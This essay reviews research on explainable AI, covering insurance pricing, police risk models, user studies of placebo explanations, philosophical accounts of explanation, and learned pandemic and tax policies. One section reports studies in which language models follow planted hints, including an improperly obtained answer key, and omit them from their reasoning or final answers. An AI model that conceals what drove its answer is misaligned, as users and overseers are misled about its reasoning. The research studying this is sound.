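An actuary can view each s, a function of one input, as a curve, and each h, a function of two inputs, as a heat map. Laub and colleagues exclude interactions among three or more inputs because such interactions are hard to draw. If g is the logarithm, a contribution of 0.2 from the driver's age multiplies the expected claims by e^0.2, or about 1.22. Most of the s and h functions are small neural networks. Nobody has to understand the weights inside them, although Lipton's decomposability would require it.

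To keep a curve smooth, training penalises the size of s(x + 1) − 2s(x) + s(x − 1). If the contributions at ages 30, 31 and 32 are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.22, this comes to −0.28. If they are 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, it is zero, so there is no penalty.

Smooth, one-way relationships make the model plausible to actuaries because they match what actuaries already expect. Laub and colleagues constrain the model itself, so the chart still shows exactly what the model does. Redrawing a jagged curve after training would make the explanation unfaithful. A US lender whose model relies on something odd must tell the applicant about it. The insurer instead tries to remove the oddity before anyone has to explain it, and might also remove a real pattern in the claims.

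Laub and colleagues think that an agreed list of requirements reduces disagreement about whether a model is interpretable. It does once the list exists, but experts may disagree about what belongs on it, and the list leaves the number of inputs to the modeller's judgement. Laub and colleagues compared their new model with other methods on artificial and real insurance data, and it was more accurate in most cases. This suggests that a model can meet the requirements without losing much accuracy, but the tests did not measure whether customers or regulators understand prices any better.

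### Public services

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues drew on their experience of more than a hundred projects to identify five uses for explanations in public services. Their main example is a system that predicts which police officers are most likely to be involved in an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force, in the next 12 months. The department can then offer those officers counselling, training or different duties.

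| Who asks | What they have to do | What the explanation should show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find errors in the model | Whether the model relies on facts recorded only after an incident |
| Ranking officer | Decide whether to adopt the model | What raises or lowers risk scores in general |
| Internal affairs staff | Decide whether to act on a prediction | Why the model flagged this officer, and whether the reasons are sensible |
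| Staff who intervene | Choose what kind of help to offer | What contributed to the risk, such as a series of high-stress calls |
| Flagged officer | Correct the record or reduce the risk | The reasons for the score and what the officer can change |

Even within one domain, this one model needs several different explanations. Their wording also matters, because a ranking officer can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data".

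Deciding whether to act is hard because the model's predictions of rare events are usually wrong. In another example, 5% of homes have a lead hazard, as do 30% of the homes a model flags. Inspectors who follow the model find six times as many hazards as they would by choosing homes at random, but 70% of their visits still find no hazard. An explanation helps if it lets inspectors skip some of those visits.

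An explanation may accurately describe a model and still mislead someone who uses it to choose an intervention. Suppose the model flags an officer because the officer has attended many high-stress calls. A change of duties should help if the calls cause incidents, but it may not if the department sends its most aggressive officers to such calls. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind "are not truly causal" and want domain experts to interpret them. Their table of users lists the flagged officer as the affected individual but omits members of the public, who are also affected if the system misses a dangerous officer.

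Amarasinghe and colleagues found no well-designed study with real users that validated an explanation method for any of the five uses. The evidence was somewhat better for finding errors and for helping affected people than for the other three uses.

### Is it the domain or the purpose?

The refused borrower and the flagged officer want much the same thing, as do the clinician and the internal affairs staff. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked whether people's requirements for an explanation depend on the domain or on their purpose. They surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and assigned each to one of five applications: personal investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis, or an offender's risk of committing another crime. The experts rated 12 qualities of an explanation from 1 to 5 for up to six purposes. Another 32 people, recruited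 online, rated the same qualities for the investment application and five of the purposes. The table shows the two groups' combined averages for three of the qualities. Completeness here means that an explanation covers everything the model uses, or applies to many of its outputs.

| Purpose | Faithfulness | Ease of understanding | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging what the system can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 3.45 |
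| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 4.07 | 3.34 |
| Adjusting how it behaves | 4.31 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.19 | 4.04 |
| Auditing the system | 4.66 | 3.60 | 4.28 |

The experts' priorities varied significantly with the purpose but not with the application. (The printed test statistic for the effect of purpose doesn't match its p-value of 0.038, but either would be significant.) An auditor can accept a difficult explanation if it is complete, while a decision-maker would prefer an easy but incomplete one.

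This supports the view that much of the apparent difference between domains is a difference in purpose. But the survey had only about seven experts per application, so it could easily have missed real differences between loans and medicine. It also measured what people think they need, which may differ from what helps them. The fraud analysts rated real explanations higher than placebos, but the real explanations made no measurable difference to their work.

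### Does faithfulness matter everywhere?

Faithfulness was rated above 4 for every purpose and had the highest average overall. US lenders must give accurate reasons whether a model or a person made the decision, and Laub and colleagues want exact descriptions of prices. A police department's developer can't find an error using an explanation that misdescribes the model. It's hard to think of a domain whose rules would knowingly accept a false explanation. If there is none, Trott and colleagues' claim about domains needs a large exception for faithfulness.

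Liao and colleagues conclude that people will compromise on faithfulness for some purposes, such as getting a first idea of what a system can do. One of their experts said that "some omission on details may be beneficial" for newcomers. But an explanation can omit details without being false. A lender who names four of 30 factors can be entirely accurate about those four. The survey had a separate rating for completeness, which varied much more than the rating for faithfulness.

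How much error is acceptable in an explanation depends mainly on how much the error would harm the person relying on it. If an approximation of a model is wrong about one applicant in 20, it still gives a newcomer a fair impression of the system, but it gives that one applicant a false reason for her refusal.

People also want explanations to be faithful to different things. The refused borrower needs an accurate explanation of the one model that scored her, while a scientist may care more about patterns that hold across many retrained models. In the survey, stability (consistent explanations for similar cases) ranked first for only one purpose, learning about a subject, where it was slightly ahead of faithfulness. Police staff choosing an intervention need to know what causes incidents, and they may not learn that from even a perfect explanation of the model.

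In the fraud experiment, random explanations did no measurable harm, but real explanations did no measurable good either, so the result does not show that faithfulness is unnecessary. One analyst said that an explanation that made no sense was a reason to stop using explanations. False explanations are also more dangerous to people who act on them.

Some differences come from the domain itself. Medical privacy restricts the use of past cases as explanations, whatever the doctor wants them for. Actuaries can build their shared expectations about claims into a model, which isn't possible in a field without such settled knowledge. Laws also apply to particular domains. The refused borrower and the flagged police officer may both want to know what to change, but Regulation B covers only the borrower.

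## Do people agree on which explanations are good?

Trott and colleagues called the acceptability of explanations subjective, which can mean at least three things. It may mean that an explanation's usefulness depends on what its audience already knows. It may mean that people rate the same explanation differently, as when two tenants disagree about whether a refusal letter explains anything. Or it may mean that there is no fact about which of two explanations is better, so preferring one is a matter of taste.

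Audiences can differ in the explanations they need and the ratings they give even if there is a fact about which explanations are good for each audience. Reading glasses that suit one customer may be useless to another, and customers may disagree about which pair they like, but an eye test can still establish which pair lets a particular customer read small print. To find out whether the quality of an explanation can be tested in this way or is a matter of taste, researchers have to measure what people can do after reading the explanation, as well as what they think of it.

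### How people explain things to each other

In 1983 a BBC reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that a proper answer would depend on what the reporter already knew, and that any answer could lead to further questions. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) uses the interview to argue that AI systems should fit their explanations to what the recipient knows, which the most common methods ignore.

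Sokol and Flach give a simpler example. Someone who wants to turn on a light needs to know only that the switch controls the bulb, while someone who wants to wire up other circuits needs to know that closing the switch lets current flow. Hardly anyone disputes that explanations depend on the audience in this way, and several formal definitions of explainability include this dependence.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reviews social science research on how people explain things. Drawing on such research, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that answers to why-questions need to be contrastive, selective and social. A contrastive answer explains why one thing happened rather than another, such as why the city paid the tenant's neighbour but not the tenant.

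A selective answer gives a few causes out of many. The causes of the decision to refuse the tenant include her landlord's last rent increase, the eviction records and the reward officials chose for training, and a letter listing every cause would be unreadable. An explanation is social because it is part of a conversation. The explainer takes into account what the other person believes, and the other person can ask again.

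Two honest explainers can answer the same question differently because they consider different alternatives or select different causes. Listeners also want different kinds of explanation. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations for automated homes, participants had no strong overall preference between causes and counterfactuals. They preferred causes when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the home was doing.

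People are poor judges of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cite a similar result for AI, in which people who had seen explanations of single decisions lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test.

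This makes it hard to interpret studies that rely on such ratings. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts and images that explained a model's output, sometimes with a commentary by a language model. The commentary raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the gain was largest for those with the least previous exposure to such explanations. Truss and colleagues didn't test whether people had understood the charts, so some of the gain may not reflect better understanding.

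### Explanations with nothing in them

If people can't tell how much they have understood, an explanation without content might satisfy them as well as a real one. Shymanski and colleagues tested this with 189 people in the United States, who chose the age at which each of several imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments over fewer years. Everyone practised on ten cases, saw the best answer after each, and then took a test of ten more without help.

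During practice, a third of the participants also saw real explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger payments. Another third saw placebos, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run. The rest saw no explanations.

In the test, people who had seen real explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years after placebos and 2.87 years after no explanations. Real explanations clearly led to better accuracy than placebos. People who had seen them also earned larger accuracy bonuses than people who had seen no explanations, though the difference in average error between these two conditions could be due to chance. Yet people gave the software agent similarly high ratings, within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether it had given them real explanations or placebos.

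That rating is a weak measure of satisfaction with the explanations, because two of its three statements were about enjoying the agent. When Shymanski and colleagues asked how much the explanations had helped, they could not show either that the two groups' answers differed or that they were equal. Ratings of the practice session were similar in all three groups, so the placebos also didn't please people significantly more than having no explanations did. The experiment is better evidence that people can like a system whose explanations teach them nothing than that they can't tell real explanations from empty ones.

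### Preferred explanations and useful ones

People can also prefer the less useful of two real explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. Sixty-five participants got a recommendation and an explanation from a simulated AI system, which was wrong a quarter of the time. For half the meals, the explanation listed the main ingredients the system had recognised, and for the other half it showed four meals the system classed as similar.

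Of these participants, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 68% found them more helpful. When the recommendation was correct, people did about equally well with either explanation. When it was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar meals but only 48% with the lists, which is no better than chance. Interviews suggest a possible reason. One person who liked the lists thought a system able to recognise steak probably knew more about its fat content than a human would. Another, when shown similar meals, often made a judgement before looking at the recommendation.

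The preference depended on the task. When Buçinca and colleagues asked another 183 people to predict the system's decisions instead of making their own, 62% preferred the similar meals. In each task, more than a third of the participants disagreed with the majority, although they all had the same information. They may have differed in what they knew about food or computers, but this is some evidence that fairly similar people prefer different explanations.

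The same mismatch between ratings and results appears with explanations of learned policies. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man for four different rewards: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life quickly. (XRL means explainable reinforcement learning.) They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

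| Explanation | Correct answers | How well people thought it helped them understand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's next rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People correctly rated the video highest, but they rated the description of the next action almost as highly. People who were "very confident" in an answer based on that description were right only 21% of the time. People did second best with the forecast of rewards but rated it lowest. Most of the forecast's advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which was easy to spot because its rewards were negative. For the other three goals, people using the forecast did little better than chance.

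People in these experiments were trying to get the answers right, so they would probably accept that as a standard for judging explanations. Their preferences were sometimes mistaken by that standard, which is evidence that a good explanation is more than one people prefer.

### Who is reading

Greater expertise doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed three robots to people with and without a background in AI. The robots took identical actions to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. One robot came with reasons for its actions in words, another with descriptions of its actions but no reasons, and the third with only the numerical values that the learning algorithm had assigned to the possible actions.

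Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same experiment, people with a background in AI associated numbers with logical thinking, even when they couldn't fully understand them. People without that background took not understanding the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. Ehsan and colleagues found that the group with the AI background was more inclined to trust the numbers too much.

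Most participants in this research come from a small part of the world. Buçinca and colleagues recruited people in the United States, as did Shymanski and colleagues, and Towers and colleagues chose people in North America and the UK. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Most sampled only Western populations and didn't consider relevant cultural differences, but drew conclusions about people more generally.

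Peters and Carman give reasons to think that culture affects which explanations people prefer. In psychological experiments, participants from countries such as the United States mostly explained behaviour by a person's beliefs, attitudes or character. Participants from countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited outside factors, such as social roles or economic hardship. A tenant who looks to outside factors might prefer a letter about the city's budget and housing rules to one about the weight the model gave her income.

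Peters and Carman knew of no study that had tested this when they wrote, and they warn against treating everyone in a country as alike. So it isn't clear whether the results about ingredient lists or game videos would hold elsewhere, and people worldwide may disagree more about explanations than these experiments suggest.

### Convincing explanations that leave out the cause

Ratings mostly measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to its recipient. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example. A language model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it chooses answer A because staying late seems generous. Someone then inserts "secretly" before "stayed late", and the model switches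 to B.

If the model answers consistently, the extra word must have changed the answer. An explanation of answer B that discussed Jordan's workload and never mentioned secrecy might convince every reader, but it would be unfaithful.

Language models readily explain their own answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model that has already answered produces its explanation in a separate computation that isn't guaranteed to use the information that led to the answer. The model could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives as one reason to doubt that the explanation is faithful.

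Many recent measurements concern reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) had 12 of these models, all with downloadable weights, answer 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to an answer key obtained without authorisation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

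The reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It also varied with the hint and was 79.4% for the unauthorised answer key, 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer.

The final answer, which is often all that a user reads, omits the hint more often than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 responses that followed a hint. In 67% of them, the final answer didn't mention the hint, though in most of these cases the reasoning had. Young found a similar gap and describes it as systematic suppression. But Young asked the models only to select an answer, so some omissions may reflect short replies.

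These percentages also depend on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young reported a rate of 74.8%, whereas Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025 with less explicit hints. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about an attempt to reproduce Chen's result, a newer language model judged the same DeepSeek-R1 reasoning significantly more faithful than an older one did.

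The same post covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, all of which sometimes followed wrong hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned it, but researchers can see only a summary of those models' reasoning, which may have omitted the hint. All 30 models were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it pointed to the right answer, by a median of 34 percentage points. Tests that use only wrong hints may therefore make models look more faithful than they are in ordinary use.

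*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Models had to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and their success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The larger models' explanations also agreed more closely with those people gave, so in this study faithful explanations tended to be plausible too. Young, by contrast, found no strong relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. A model may get better at finding changes that would alter its answer without getting better at reporting what produced that answer.

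Anthropic considers the written reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 a good reflection of what the model does next. Such reasoning can help people predict a model's behaviour even if it omits some causes. But readers can't assume that a model needed every step they see. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), adding a hint to a question sharply reduced the number of written steps that affected the answer.

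An explanation that sounds self-critical isn't necessarily more reliable either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six models judge the age of authors and then explain their mistakes after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 out of 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". Although it described the bias most fluently, the bias affected its judgements more than those of any other model.

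An explanation's faithfulness may be hard to measure, but it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The word "secretly" either changed the answer or it didn't. If two explanations are equally clear but only one mentions the word, one of them is objectively better for someone who wants to know why the answer changed.

### Can something be an explanation if nobody understands it?

The most faithful account of a neural network may be one that nobody can understand, such as a printout of its weights. Philosophers disagree about whether such an account is an explanation.

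*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) defines an explanation as an argument whose premises are true, include at least one general law, and logically imply the event. The definition doesn't mention an audience. In the rent grant case, the formula and the pass mark can serve as the law. Combined with the facts about the tenant, they imply that the city refuses her. The argument is valid whether or not she can follow it, and by the same reasoning, a printout of a million weights would explain a network's decision about her.

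Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that people who ask about AI systems want explanations of this scientific kind. These people ask about a particular model or decision, and the answer needs to describe at most the causal relationships between that model's variables.

Hempel and Oppenheim's account also has a well-known counterexample. Anyone can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, argues that an explanation answers a why-question, and that context determines what the question is, including which alternatives it compares and which kinds of factor are relevant. The explanation of why the tenant was refused therefore depends on whether she asks why her neighbour got the grant and she didn't, or why the city considers income at all.

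Kitcher and Salmon (1987) objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* that if nothing limits what counts as relevant, any truth could explain any other. An astrologer could declare the tenant's star sign relevant. Having no limits would almost mean that there are no facts about which explanations are good. But someone explaining a policy's decision can rerun the policy with a different star sign and see that the decision stays the same.

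Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021), in *What is Interpretability?*, defend the audience-free view for neural networks. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Whether something is an explanation depends on how it relates to what it explains, as accounts like Hempel and Oppenheim's describe, and not on whether anyone understands it.
2. Making an explanation more complex doesn't change that relation.
3. The outputs of neural networks have explanations of this kind, even if they are very complex.
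4. Neural networks are therefore explainable.

On this view, what people lack is an interpretation, which turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

Pragmatists reject premise 1. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory Pragmatism*, treat explaining as communication. In their view, a model is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information that lets it draw the conclusions it needs. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should aim for understanding, and that simplified models can provide it even if they aren't strictly true. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such models to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. They warn that a simplified model misleads people who don't know where it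 stops working.

Some of this dispute is about the word "explanation". Erasmus and colleagues can agree that a printout wouldn't help the tenant, and Nyrup and Robinson can agree that it contains enough to derive the refusal. But the word matters if the city has promised her an explanation. On the audience-free view, the city could keep that promise by sending her the printout. The pragmatist view fits the promise better, because she asked for an explanation in order to do something with it. A placebo wouldn't be an explanation on either view just because it satisfied her.

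Trott and colleagues were right that acceptability varies from person to person, since it depends on whether people treat an explanation as good enough. But one explanation can still be better than another for a given purpose. Suppose the city has two versions of its refusal letter. It could show each version to a group of tenants and ask what income would have got the refused tenant the grant. If most readers of one version correctly answer £1,400 and most readers of the other get it wrong, the first is better for this purpose, even if tenants prefer the second.

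If both versions work equally well, the disagreement is only a matter of taste, and the city can let tenants choose. The decision is harder if the versions suit different purposes, such as reapplying and checking for discrimination, and the city can send only one. The city then has to decide which purpose matters more, and an experiment on explanations can't settle that.

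## How have learned pandemic policies been explained?

Two learned policies from the COVID-19 pandemic come with detailed published explanations. Trott and colleagues trained one in a simulation of the United States and did not endorse it for real use. The Greek government used the other, called Eva, to decide which travellers to test at its borders in summer 2020.

### A simulated United States

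The American simulation has 51 state-level actors, one for each state and one for Washington, D.C. Each actor sets a restriction level from 1 (the loosest) to 10, and can change it at most once every 28 days. A federal planner sets a subsidy, a direct payment of up to about $55 per person per day, and can change it every 90 days.

Everyone in a state belongs to one of four groups: susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated. By convention, the recovered group includes people who have died, and the simulation always counts 2% of the group as dead. Stricter restrictions slow infections after a 29-day delay and also raise unemployment.

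Every actor learns to maximise social welfare, a weighted sum of a health index H and an economic index E:

F = αH + (1 − α)E

H rises as deaths fall, and E rises with economic output, including subsidies. Keeping everything open all year gives H = 0 and E = 1, and closing everything gives H = 1 and E = 0. The priority the actor gives to health is α, which is between 0 and 1. For the federal planner, E also accounts for the cost of borrowing the money the planner pays out. Subsidies reduce the economic loss from restrictions, so the planner can use them to encourage states to be stricter.

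Governors had not stated a value for α, so Trott and colleagues inferred one for each government by assuming that its actual choices in 2020 were the best ones for some α. This makes it easier to compare learned policies with real ones, but it treats whatever governors did as evidence of what they wanted. Trott and colleagues say that anyone using such a system in practice should specify the priorities first.

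### From conditions to a restriction level

The policy is log-linear, a form that Trott and colleagues chose because it is simple and explainable. The probability that state i chooses level j is

P(level j) = exp(Σₖ oₖWₖⱼ + bᵢⱼ) / Zᵢ

Here oₖ is the value of input k, such as the number of infected people, and Wₖⱼ is the weight of that input for level j, which is the same for all states. The bias bᵢⱼ is state i's own leaning towards level j, and dividing by Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

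Suppose there are only three levels and four inputs, and that 70% of a state's people are susceptible, 10% infected, 10% recovered and 10% vaccinated. With these invented weights, the scores inside the brackets of the formula are 0, 1 and 2:

| Level | Susceptible | Infected | Recovered | Vaccinated | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
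| High | 2 | 10 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The score for the high level, for example, is 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 2. The exponentials of the three scores are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 9% for low, 24% for medium and 67% for high. If the state then vaccinates another 30% of its people, the scores become 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the probability of the high level falls to 47%.

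The probabilities depend only on the differences between the levels' scores. Adding 3 to each of the three scores would multiply every exponential by the same number and leave the probabilities unchanged. A positive weight for the high level can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the weights for the other levels.

A resident who asks why her state has strict rules can learn from the table that widespread infection made them likely. But a state in the same condition had a 9% chance of the low level, so the strict rules are partly due to chance. The level may also reflect conditions up to 28 days old, because the state can't change its level until 28 days have passed.

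### What the policies achieved in the simulation

Trott and colleagues compared the learned policies with the real ones by running both in the simulation, from 22 March 2020 to 30 April 2021. The learned policies were stricter at first and then loosened faster. They led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment.

Federal welfare was 4.7% higher under the learned policies, and welfare rose for 33 of the 51 state-level actors. The federal planner paid out an average of $35 billion in subsidies, compared with $630 billion in reality. The smaller subsidies help explain why the states gained less consistently than the federal government, since subsidies raise a state's welfare but the federal government has to borrow to pay for them.

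The $35 billion in subsidies depends on α, the weight the federal planner gives to health relative to the economy, so it does not show that subsidies are wasteful. When Trott and colleagues made health four times as important to the planner, relative to the economy, average subsidies rose more than a hundredfold, to $4.4 trillion. Officials could not use any explanation of the trained policy to decide which α to choose.

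### Reading the weights

Trott and colleagues explain their policy with a chart of the state-level weights and biases. They report that the policy tends to be stricter when more people are susceptible or infected, and looser when more have recovered or been vaccinated. They say this confirms several intuitions.

One row of weights was less intuitive because it made the policy loosen strongly as time passed, whatever else was happening. Under this policy, states would respond less strictly to a dangerous new variant late in the pandemic than to the same case numbers in the first month. Nothing in the reward discouraged this dependence on time, and the formal list of the policy's inputs doesn't include elapsed time. The chart therefore exposed a flaw that someone might otherwise have missed, which is the kind of benefit Doshi-Velez and Kim expected from explanations.

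Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner could train the policy to rely less on time, or not at all, but this might not be enough. In the simulation, vaccination starts on a fixed date in January 2021 and then reaches 0.3% of each state's population every day, so the vaccinated share reveals the date. Recoveries and deaths can also only increase. A policy that isn't given the time could use any of these to track it, and its chart would appear to show a sensible response to vaccination.

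The other weights are harder to interpret than they look. Policies that perform well respond strongly to changes in recovery and vaccination rates according to the paper's abstract, but to rises in infection rates according to its passage on explainability. Both descriptions could fit the same policy, because the weights on the four groups aren't unique.

The equations of the simulation make the four groups add up to the state's whole population, and the policy takes all four as inputs. In the example with three levels, one could add 2 to each of the high level's four weights. This would raise its score by exactly 2 in every possible situation, since the shares always add up to 100%, and subtracting 2 from the bias would cancel the change. Here are three versions of the weights for the high level:

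| Version | Susceptible | Infected | Recovered | Vaccinated | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 10 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Third | −8 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 10 |

If the medium level's numbers are half of these, all three versions give the same probabilities on every day of the simulation. But a reader of the second version would think the policy ignores recoveries and vaccinations, while a reader of the third would think it responds strongly to them and ignores infections.

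The differences between the weights are the same in every version. The weight for infected people is 8 more than the weight for susceptible people, and the weight for vaccinated people is 4 less. In a fixed population, group sizes change only when people move from one group to another, and these differences show how each move affects the score. If 1% of the state's people catch the virus, the score for the high level rises by 0.08, and if 1% get vaccinated, it falls by 0.04.

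Part of Trott and colleagues' interpretation still holds after this correction. If strict levels have a positive weight for infected people and a negative one for recovered people, then recoveries do loosen the policy, and the same reasoning applies when susceptible people get vaccinated. But the signs of the weights aren't enough to determine how the policy responds to new infections, because susceptible and infected people both make it stricter. The effect of an infection depends on which weight is larger.

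The biases have the same problem. In the example, the bias towards the high level could be 0, −2 or 10. If the inputs are shares of the population, the shift is the same for every state, so readers can still compare states. If the inputs are numbers of people, the shift is larger for larger states, so a chart of the biases doesn't reliably show which states lean towards strictness.

Deaths add another ambiguity because they are also an input and always equal 2% of recoveries. A weight of −2 on recoveries therefore has the same effect as a weight of −100 on deaths. The first looks reasonable, but the second looks like a policy that relaxes restrictions because people are dying. The two weights would have different effects only if something changed the ratio of deaths to recoveries, such as a new treatment that lowered the death rate.

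The designers could easily have fixed most of this by leaving out deaths and the susceptible group. The example would then have had weights of 8 for infected, −4 for recovered and −4 for vaccinated people, with a bias of 2. Each weight would describe the effect of someone moving from the susceptible group to the group with that weight. Trott and colleagues warn against over-interpreting explanations of complex models such as deep neural networks, but this linear formula was also easy to over-interpret.

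The published weights are also averages over ten training runs with different random seeds. If the runs produced different policies, the average may not describe any of them. The chart covers only the state-level policy. The federal planner uses a similar formula that is just as simple in form, but its inputs are ten kinds of information for each of the 51 states, and it chooses among 20 subsidy levels. That makes about 10,000 weights, too many for anyone to take in.

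### Why the weights can't show that the policy is right

Reading the weights perfectly would still only tell us what the policy does. Whether the policy would save lives depends on how well the simulation that trained it matches reality. Trott and colleagues calibrated the simulation on data from 2020 and checked its predictions for early 2021. The predictions accounted for 54% of the variance in unemployment and 35% of the variance in deaths, where 100% would be perfect prediction and 0% no better than always predicting the average.

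One likely source of error is that the simulation calculates each state's infection rate only from its restrictions and a constant. Suppose people chose to stay at home when they heard about rising deaths, at about the same time as governors tightened the rules. In the simulation, the whole effect would come from the rules, and a policy trained there would learn to rely on them too much. Inspecting the weights would show accurately how the policy works but would not reveal the mistake. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that the link between restrictions and infections could be a spurious correlation. They also list other simplifications, such as assuming that infections don't cross state lines and that the pandemic affects everyone in the same way.

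They did test how much errors in two estimates would matter, varying the effect of restrictions on transmission by up to 15% in either direction and the effect on unemployment by up to 50%. The learned policies still beat the real ones in most combinations, though not when both effects were much stronger than expected. This is useful evidence about errors in those two estimates, but it doesn't cover anything missing from the simulation.

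The comparison with real governors also favors the learned policies. The policies started in March 2020 in the simulation, but they had trained on a simulation built from data for all of 2020. Trott and colleagues say this training stands in for scientific estimates and past experience. Real governors had much less of either in March 2020.

### A tax policy without an intuitive explanation

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues from the same research group had taken the opposite approach to income tax, using a deep neural network to set the rates in a small simulated economy. The network achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The group also tried linear planners, which performed significantly worse than the standard tax systems in the comparison, and left them out of the main results.

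In the tax simulation, policies restricted to a readable form performed much worse. In the pandemic simulation, Trott and colleagues showed that a log-linear policy could outperform the real policies, but they reported no comparison with a neural network, so it is unclear how much welfare, if any, was lost by using a readable policy.

The neural network's tax schedules were unlike any standard system. In the 2021 version with four workers, the average rates were highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues wrote that it was "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of the schedules because the simulated economies were so complex. They took these peculiarities as evidence that the system adapts well to each economy. They may be right, since the schedules did beat the alternatives, but a schedule can do that and still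 contain some rates that are accidents of training.

Zheng and colleagues could explain parts of the economy, but not the network. Only the most skilled worker earned enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket rose, the two least skilled workers also lost income, because the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone from them. This is a good reason to keep the rate low, but in the terms of the ISO/IEC draft it is a justification, because they didn't show that the network set a low rate for this reason.

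In a simpler economy, where everyone makes a single decision, economic theory explains the learned policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the learned tax schedule matches Saez's optimal one to within statistical noise. Someone who wants to know why those rates are good can read Saez's derivation and ignore the network. This works only where theory already gives the optimal policy, which is also where a learned policy is least needed.

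Zheng and colleagues also tested the tax policy on people playing a version of the game for real money. They picked one effective schedule from their simulations, called it the "Camelback" because of its shape, and kept its seven rates fixed instead of letting the network set them. It did about as well as Saez's formula on equality and productivity, and better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to the poor. A government could also use a network to search for a schedule, then publish and enact only the schedule. Taxpayers would have a simple rule that never changed without notice, although they still wouldn't know why the rates had two humps.

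### Later economic planners

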